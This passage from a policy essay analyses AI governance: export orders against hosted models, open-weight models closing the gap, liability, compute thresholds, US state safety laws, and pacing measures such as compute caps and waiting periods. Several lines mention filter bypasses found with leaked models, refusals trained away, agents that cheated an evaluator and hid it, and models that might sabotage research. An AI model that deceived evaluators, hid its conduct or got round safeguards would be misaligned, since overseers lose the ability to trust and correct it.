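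The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled software. A skilled engineer can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the compiled version, yet the rules do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks some outputs, such as code for an attack, might count as controlled technology. That would justify controls on those outputs, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block them.

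On June 23 a customer with employees in Canada asked a court to set the order aside. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. Transformer objected that officials had acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

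### Weights that people have already downloaded

These measures don't work on published weights, and O'Brien and colleagues leave open models out of their scheme because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. A developer can release a safer version, but nobody has to install it. Users can also train away any refusals a model has. When the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of offensive hacking and risky biology tasks, the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

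Published weights can weaken the controls on hosted models too. O'Brien and colleagues imagine criminals who use a leaked model to invent prompts that get past a hosted model's filters. The developer can't fix the filters fast enough and has to shut the hosted model down.

A careful developer of open models therefore has to do its safety work before publication. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model on October 23, 2026 and published the weights on November 4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot first measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it. This is probably better than teaching the model to refuse, because an outsider has to restore the missing skill instead of just removing the refusals. The twelve days of hosting also gave Moonshot a chance to discover a problem and keep the weights private. Twelve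 days is not long, though, given that Anthropic and the government took eighteen to settle a dispute over one bypass.

Governments keep some influence over the largest open models because running them takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters. At two bytes each, the weights take up six terabytes, which would fill the memory of 75 Nvidia H100 chips. Renting that many costs about $135 an hour, at $1.80 per chip. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Rented chips look like a plausible one. A government could forbid cloud companies from running a particular model for customers they haven't identified. That would inconvenience a small criminal group, but not a state with its own data centres, and compressed versions of a model need fewer chips.

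### Three months behind the frontier

The best open models are now close enough to the best closed ones to limit what a late check on closed models can achieve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

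Other measurements give a somewhat longer gap. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. For hacking ability, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. So less than five months after the government withdrew Fable 5, anyone with enough chips could download a model with greater general ability. That doesn't mean Kimi is better at hacking, especially since Moonshot reduced its skill at writing exploits, but the next developer may not take that precaution.

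If officials keep a closed model off the market, the public is protected at most until the ban ends or an open model with the same dangerous ability appears, whichever comes first. With a gap of 93 days before the open model appears, a one-year ban would protect people for about three months. The real gap is probably longer, because companies have private models that are ahead of their public ones, as Raschka points out, and because keeping a model private stops open-weight developers from training on its answers.

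Limiting access to the best closed models is still useful, because defenders can use three months to find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good tools. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that such limits no longer achieve much. Defenders must act quickly, though. In an October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases. The browser's developers had published those fixes but not yet delivered them to users.

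### Controls that a state can ignore

The tools for restricting models that run on a company's servers are fairly mature. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or limit what people do with a model at the time of use. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology. These include identifying account holders, limiting the rate of requests, filtering answers and suspending a model. Ansari relied on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings, agreed with five, and was one step more cautious about the other two.

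Providers built their account systems mainly to send bills and stop abuse. Ansari notes that these systems provide a basis for controlling access to models but are not yet a working control. In June 2026, Anthropic could identify its account holders but couldn't sort them by nationality, which the order required. A government that wants to restrict access based on information providers don't already collect has to tell them early enough to collect it.

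Ansari also asked which controls would withstand different opponents, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Such a state controls the servers, so it can disable the filters, falsify the logs and ignore an order to stop. Retraining a model can remove its internal safeguards, although controls outside the model, such as a provider's own filter, can survive. The fifteen controls are therefore a good reason to prefer hosted models to published ones, and a reason to protect the weights from theft.

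### Making developers pay

Withdrawing a model prevents further harm but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5 online and been wrong about the bypass, the victims would have borne the loss unless they could sue.

The prospect of a liability suit can lead a developer to add a filter, delay a release or drop a feature without an order from any official, but only if its managers believe they would lose in court.

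In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Gabriel Weil gives two reasons why current American law doesn't give developers enough reason to expect to pay for the harm they cause. Victims generally have to prove negligence, so a developer that took reasonable care may owe nothing even if its model remained very dangerous. Courts also have little freedom to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. Weil would make developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm however careful they had been, as people who blast dynamite or keep tigers already must.

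Strict liability does little about harms too large for a company and its insurers to pay for, as Weil acknowledges in Noema. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes to "pull forward" the liability. When a developer causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, and the accident shows that the developer was also running an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

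The earlier example of a developer worth $50 billion shows how this would work. Its owners turned down a $100 million precaution that would have halved a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk of a $1 trillion disaster, because it was worth only $25 million to them. They bore $50 million a year of the expected harm, and the public bore the other $950 million. Now suppose that the same weakness also has a 5% chance each year of causing a small accident. To shift the public's share to the company, a court would have to set punitive damages at

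$950 million / 0.05 = $19 billion

for each small accident. If the precaution halves the chance of both kinds of accident, it now saves the owners $475 million in expected punitive damages, plus the original $25 million. The total of $500 million is exactly what the precaution is worth to the public, so the company will pay for it.

### Near misses, proof and insurance

Weil's proposal depends on small accidents happening before large ones. If the chance of a small accident in the example were 1% a year, the damages would have to be $95 billion, more than the company is worth. The risk of losing everything would still justify the $100 million precaution, but not one that cost more than $275 million. And if a disaster came without a smaller accident first, there would be no case in which to award the damages. In an article for LawAI, Weil accepts this limit and also concedes that liability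 can't make a developer pay for the harm it does by starting a race among its rivals.

A company could also prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. In the example, a measure that halved only the small accidents would save the company $475 million a year and do almost nothing for the public. Weil recognises this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. The condition is sensible, but it requires a court to work out how the two risks are connected when the larger event has never happened.

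The size of the award is just as hard to settle. The break-in at Hugging Face is the sort of accident Weil has in mind, since it did limited damage but suggested that something worse was possible. Suppose one expert expects a trillion-dollar disaster for every 10,000 incidents like it, and another expects one for every million. The first estimate would support punitive damages of about $100 million, and the second about $1 million. Ordinary liability avoids such disputes, but Weil's version requires the court to estimate harm that didn't occur. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he suggests that safety researchers do the preparatory work for this calculation.

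Even under strict liability, a hospital that sues over an attack has to show that the model contributed to it. Anthropic's tests of Amazon's technique suggest that a developer would defend itself by arguing that if eight other models could have written the same code, the attack would probably have happened anyway. The hospital also needs evidence. Anthropic required customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for thirty days, so if the hospital took two months to trace the attack, the record of the conversation might be gone.

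Compulsory insurance would partly solve the bankruptcy problem. According to Harvard College (2026), Weil's current framework includes it and requires more cover as models gain dangerous capabilities. An insurer has its own money at stake and can ask for test results before setting a price, so insurance has an effect before release. In the example, however, the $100 million precaution would be worth buying on financial grounds alone only if the company and its insurer could together pay $200 billion. Insurance can cover a moderately large harm but not a trillion-dollar one, and no payment could compensate people who had died.

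Liability should matter most to developers about to publish weights, because they can't limit later claims by withdrawing the model. But the leading open model in December 2026 came from a Chinese company, and an American victim who won a judgment against the company might still have trouble collecting.

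## Combining early and late checks

A victim who can't collect damages from a foreign developer would have been better off if someone had tested the model before the developer published its weights. But no government can test every new model thoroughly, and compute alone is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. The usual compromise is for officials to use training compute to choose which models to test, then use the results of tests on the finished models to decide what happens to them.

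### The two-stage filter

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which appeared shortly after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, argues for this arrangement. The aim is to catch abilities that no current model has but that a larger one might. If a new generation of models turns out to be harmless, the regulator can raise the threshold.

Suppose developers produce 1,000 new models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A compute threshold selects 60 models for testing, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. The tests catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10% of harmless ones.

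| Policy | Models tested | Dangerous models among them | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 99 |
| Test above a good threshold | 60 | 9 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Test above a poor threshold | 60 | 6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

With the good threshold, testing the other 940 models would stop, on average, only 0.8 additional dangerous models. If the tests cost $1 million per model, each additional dangerous model stopped would cost about $1.2 billion. With the poor threshold, that cost falls to about $290 million.

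Even perfect tests would stop only six of the ten dangerous models, because the compute threshold misses the other four, so they are never tested.

Securing model weights matters as much as selecting which models to test. If 40% of dangerous models escape before testing, the good threshold stops only 4.3 dangerous models in time, fewer than the poor threshold would stop with perfect security. Crossing a compute threshold should therefore trigger a duty to protect the model's weights as well as put the model in line for testing.

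Critics of compute thresholds would rather measure dangerous abilities directly. Transformer argues that this would mean running expensive tests on every new model, which large companies could afford but many startups could not. It also argues that developers are unlikely to hide large training runs, because they would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it.

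This is a good argument against testing every model in depth, but there are cheaper ways to find models that a threshold misses. Running a $5,000 general benchmark on all 940 models would cost $4.7 million, and officials could then test the strongest ones in depth. Versions of SB 1047 included a similar measure, a clause that also covered models as capable as those above the threshold, which Transformer calls "a bit of a fudge". The clause can't trigger checks before training, but it would catch some efficient models before release.

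The harder problem is that a threshold can become outdated without anyone noticing. The tests catch 80% of the dangerous models they are used on, whether the threshold selects 9 or 6, so the agency's records look equally good. The public may also assume that an untested model without restrictions has passed a test. Random checks would be of limited help. If the agency tested 100 of the 940 unselected models, it would have only about a 30% chance of catching at least one of the four dangerous ones.

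Transformer's argument relied on the leading models of 2024 consistently being the ones trained with the most compute. That assumption is weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a figure three American states have written into law.

### Four laws, stage by stage

The EU's AI Act imposes the earliest duty. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Notice can come this early because developers have to allocate compute before a large training run, according to the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

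California's SB 53 (archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York's rewritten RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly) use almost the same definitions.

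| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumption above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning | Same as California | Same as California |
| Before or during training | Notice within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing the threshold | No notice of a run; large developers publish how they secure unreleased weights | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement before a large developer may "develop" a model | Same as New York |
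| Internal use | Covered if essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights | Large developers send the state a risk summary, normally every three months | Same as California | Same as California |
| At release | Risk duties continue | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report |
| After a serious incident | Report to the authorities | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
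| Timing | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Enacted September 2025 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |

Lawmakers have already amended two of these laws. The EU's changes took effect in July 2026. They postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the rewritten version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

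Under the original New York act, a model was covered only if its compute also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Dropping that condition was sensible, because a fall in chip prices could have exempted a model without making it any safer. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $125 million at the chip prices used for the hypothetical model, so a 25% fall would have taken it below $100 million.

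### What the early duties require

New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and need not mention planned compute or safety precautions. Although the requirement resembles a licence, officials don't judge whether the training is safe. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which comes to $145,000 over the imagined 145-day run, or about 0.1% of the cost of the chips.

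The more substantial early duty in the state laws is to publish a safety framework describing how a large developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, the developer's capability thresholds, and the risks of internal use. The developer chooses its own commitments, and the state can penalize it for breaking them. In New York and Illinois, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue.

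The state laws therefore have only part of a two-stage filter. They select models by compute and leave the assessment to the developer, but none gives officials the power to hold back a model that does badly. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53's approach a way out of an "evidence dilemma". Acting too soon can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed, so California first makes companies produce evidence. This is a reasonable first step, provided that lawmakers act on the evidence.

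Illinois goes further in checking what companies report. Its law is the first state law to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report but may redact it, so the public still can't see all the evidence available to the auditor. The audit examines whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether a model is safe. A company that carefully follows a weak framework could pass.

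The EU law comes closer to correcting an outdated threshold. A developer can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, which can reduce false positives. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its tested abilities, number of users or access to tools, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. This can reduce false negatives, but most of this information is available only after training.

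### Internal use and stolen weights

All four laws have something to say about models before release, but they leave large gaps.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market (Springlex, *Article 52 Procedure*). This exclusion might have applied to the research prototype that broke into Hugging Face. A model that writes the code for a company's commercial product may still be covered, because the Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market.

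The three state laws require large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers can't compare them.

Under all three state laws, theft of a model's weights is a reportable critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, or if it fits another category, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A developer might therefore have no duty to report that a spy had copied the weights of an unreleased frontier model. If officials learn of the theft only after it has hurt someone, they have lost their best chance to help contain it.

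The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so it would count as a reportable incident in California only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. There is some basis for arguing that they did. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that the agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. But OpenAI would have to report the incident only if the model had also been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. For smaller models, California only encourages developers to report.

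Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by making any confirmed theft of frontier weights reportable, even if no one has been hurt. Singer and colleagues also want California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### Keeping the thresholds current

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a rule will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations favour a threshold based on compute over one based on tested ability. The department can only make recommendations, so the legislature would still have to pass any new threshold. New York's regulator can add reporting duties itself, which should be quicker, but it cannot change the 10^26 compute threshold, which is set in the statute.

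Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers operate in all of them. Levi and colleagues call the result a patchwork. The laws cover nearly the same models but differ more in what they require. Reporting deadlines vary, and only one state requires audits. Uniform coverage makes compliance easier, but a dangerous model trained with slightly less than 10^26 FLOP falls outside all three laws.

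### The bill Anthropic circulated

A federal law could replace some of these state rules. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording because it was "not precise enough".

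The court requirement responds to a real problem. In June 2026 officials forced two of Anthropic's models offline by letter, and a judge might have noticed that the order was much broader than its purpose. But it is hard to show that a danger is "imminent" when it depends on what a thief or a later user will do. When OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, it treated that uncertainty as a reason for precautions. Under the draft bill, the same uncertainty would count in favour of release. The bill would therefore lead to fewer wrongful shutdowns but more missed dangers.

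Safety advocates called the proposal weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The lack of licensing for evaluators is a particular concern if companies can choose their own, because they might choose lenient ones. Illinois addresses this with rules on auditors' competence and financial interests. If a federal law overrode those rules without including equivalent ones, developers would face weaker checks than Illinois will require in 2028.

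### Regulating the developer instead of the model

The state laws and the AI Act all start with individual models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes starting with the company instead. Duties would apply to any developer that meets a condition such as spending more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and development. The figure is illustrative.

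Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in part that training compute is becoming harder to count. Developers restart failed runs from saved copies, and lawmakers have to decide whether the repeated work counts twice. A model that keeps learning after release may have no clear end to its training. If a covered model invents a better design, lawmakers also have to decide whether a cheaper model built on that design is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer each of these questions, but states might answer them differently, and companies would have reasons to exploit the gaps.

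They also object to using dangerous abilities as the trigger for regulation. If finding such an ability brought a developer under regulation, the developer would have a reason not to look for one.

They also argue that many risks don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable training method, or hire someone who sabotages its security. Dozens of small models working together might do what one large model can. A capable agent that knows little about biology might become dangerous when its developer combines it with a weaker model that knows a lot. Rules that apply to the company can cover all of these risks. They can also require disclosures at regular intervals, so nobody has to decide whether an updated model is a "new" one.

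Ball and Ramakrishnan compare a frontier developer to a bank, whose products can become risky overnight because of something the bank does elsewhere. Drug regulation works differently because a medicine, once made, stays much the same. The comparison with banks fits hosted models quite well but open-weight models less well, since the developer's later conduct has no effect on copies that other people already run.

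A spending trigger would have covered Anthropic, which spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Even if only an eighth of that went to research, the company would have passed $1 billion in three months. The trigger would also have covered OpenAI's prototype, whether or not the company meant to release it.

Such a trigger still misses dangerous models from small developers. In the earlier example, the poor threshold selects 6 of the 10 dangerous models. Adding a company-based rule can bring the total back to 9 if three of the four missed models belong to large companies, but only to 7 if three belong to small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge this weakness and say they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They suggest making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models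 to defend them.

They are less worried that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already treat related companies as one in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and there are so few frontier developers that an attempt to hide one would be obvious.

The state laws already combine the two kinds of trigger, but their heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP *and* earn more than $500 million. A well-funded new laboratory with no sales escapes those duties, although it would meet a test based on research spending. A rich company also escapes them if all its models are efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold.

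Suppose a compute trigger covers 6 of 10 dangerous models, a spending trigger covers 8, and 5 meet both conditions. A law that applies only when both conditions are met covers 5 of the models, while one that applies when either is met covers 9. If testing catches 80% of the dangerous models covered, the first law stops 4 and the second stops 7.2 on average. The broader law also covers more harmless projects, so it suits notice, security and testing requirements better than bans.

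### Limiting the pace of development

A filter tries to separate dangerous models from harmless ones. The AI Futures Project doubts that anyone can do this reliably enough as AI takes over AI research, and proposed in August 2026 that the government also control how fast developers improve their models. It set out four options:

| Option | Example of the rule | What auditors must establish |
|---|---|---|
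| Temporary pause | Companies use all their compute to run existing models | Whether anyone is still training or experimenting |
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | How the company divides its compute |
| Limit on models used for research | Only models that finished training nine months ago may automate AI research | Which model did which work |
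| Limit on risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Whether a risk estimate is credible |

The AI Futures Project would generally begin with the simpler options and move to harder ones, but would use either minimum compute shares or a limit on research models, not both. It considers a risk limit the best of the four if officials carry it out well. A company could then move faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But a careless or hostile government could easily misuse a risk limit, just as it could misuse safety cases.

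Under minimum compute shares, a company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety research. Auditors would not need to decide whether each project concerned safety, because a company that used the compute set aside for that research to improve its models would give the improvements to its competitors.

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turned the idea into a more detailed scheme. A company first logs every job on its chips, including who started it and how long it ran. It then converts the different chips to a common unit and sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and people. Finally, it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. Their invented example shows how a company might change its allocation:

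| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Making models more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capability work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster) by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

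A crude calculation shows why the delay is not longer. Cutting capability work from 66% of a company's compute to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute quadruples each year, roughly as Anthropic's spending on compute has, the amount available for capability work returns to its original level after about thirteen months and keeps growing.

The scheme fixes a weakness in thresholds for single runs. A company can't avoid the cap by training several smaller models or shifting work to reinforcement learning, because both count toward the total. But the cap does not identify a dangerous model or stop a thief. It slows useful research as well as dangerous research, and someone who thinks current safeguards are adequate will see the year's delay as a year without better medicines or software. It would also restrict American companies while foreign rivals continued, although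 those rivals would have weaker American models to learn from.

### Checking the figures

Companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. Dean and Larsen concede in the full version of their proposal that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they believe further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

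One proposal is to publish descriptions of about 30 projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If 10% of that compute were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%, but six fresh samples over three months would raise it to 97%. These figures assume that readers recognise a misleading description, which is the hard part, because a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI could describe an experiment that also improves capabilities as a study of reliability and be partly right.

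Dean and Larsen would first have companies include the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks, because California forbids materially false statements about those frameworks. They would later move the disclosures into financial reports or a law with larger penalties. The disclosures would also help with measures that don't cap compute, since an auditor who can account for every chip is more likely to notice a training run that avoids the required safeguards.

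### Waiting before a model does AI research

A waiting period restricts what the developer does with a trained model, but not the training run itself. When training ends, staff may test the model and study its behaviour, but for a fixed time they may not use it to build more capable models. During that time, they use an older model for that work.

Anthropic's trial wait is 14 days, while the AI Futures Project suggests perhaps nine months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model arrives every two months and makes research 10% faster than the one before. A 14-day wait would keep researchers on the previous model for nearly a quarter of the time, slowing research by about 2%. A nine-month wait would keep them four and a half generations behind on average, slowing research by about 35% if models kept arriving at the same rate.

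Gould and Bostock's forecasts also suggest that short waits have small effects. But the AI Futures Project wants both to slow research and to postpone the time when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. If evaluators discover during the wait that a model tends to do either, it has not yet had a chance to influence its successor.

Whether 14 days is enough depends on how long the checks take. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that laboratories publish both the time they take to build and the time they take to check. Two weeks looks short by the second figure, since Transluce's first assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks, METR spent eleven at Anthropic, and OpenAI needed from May until July to understand what its agents were doing. A company could set a minimum of 14 days and extend it until the evaluators had finished, but it would also need to give them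 a deadline so that a slow assessor couldn't block the model indefinitely.

Waiting periods directly address the danger that a flawed model does months of internal work before anyone tests it. They do nothing about harm during training, which is when the trouble at OpenAI began, and the weights are just as easy to steal while the model waits. Verification is also difficult, because the same model might be fixing a customer's software and improving a training algorithm at the same time. An auditor would need detailed logs of its work.

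A long wait also raises the question of what counts as a new model, which Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid. If a developer finds a safety problem after eight months and retrains the model to fix it, a strict rule restarts the nine-month wait, which gives the developer a reason not to fix the problem. An exception for small safety fixes would remove that incentive, but auditors would have to make sure that the fixes did not also make the model better at AI research.
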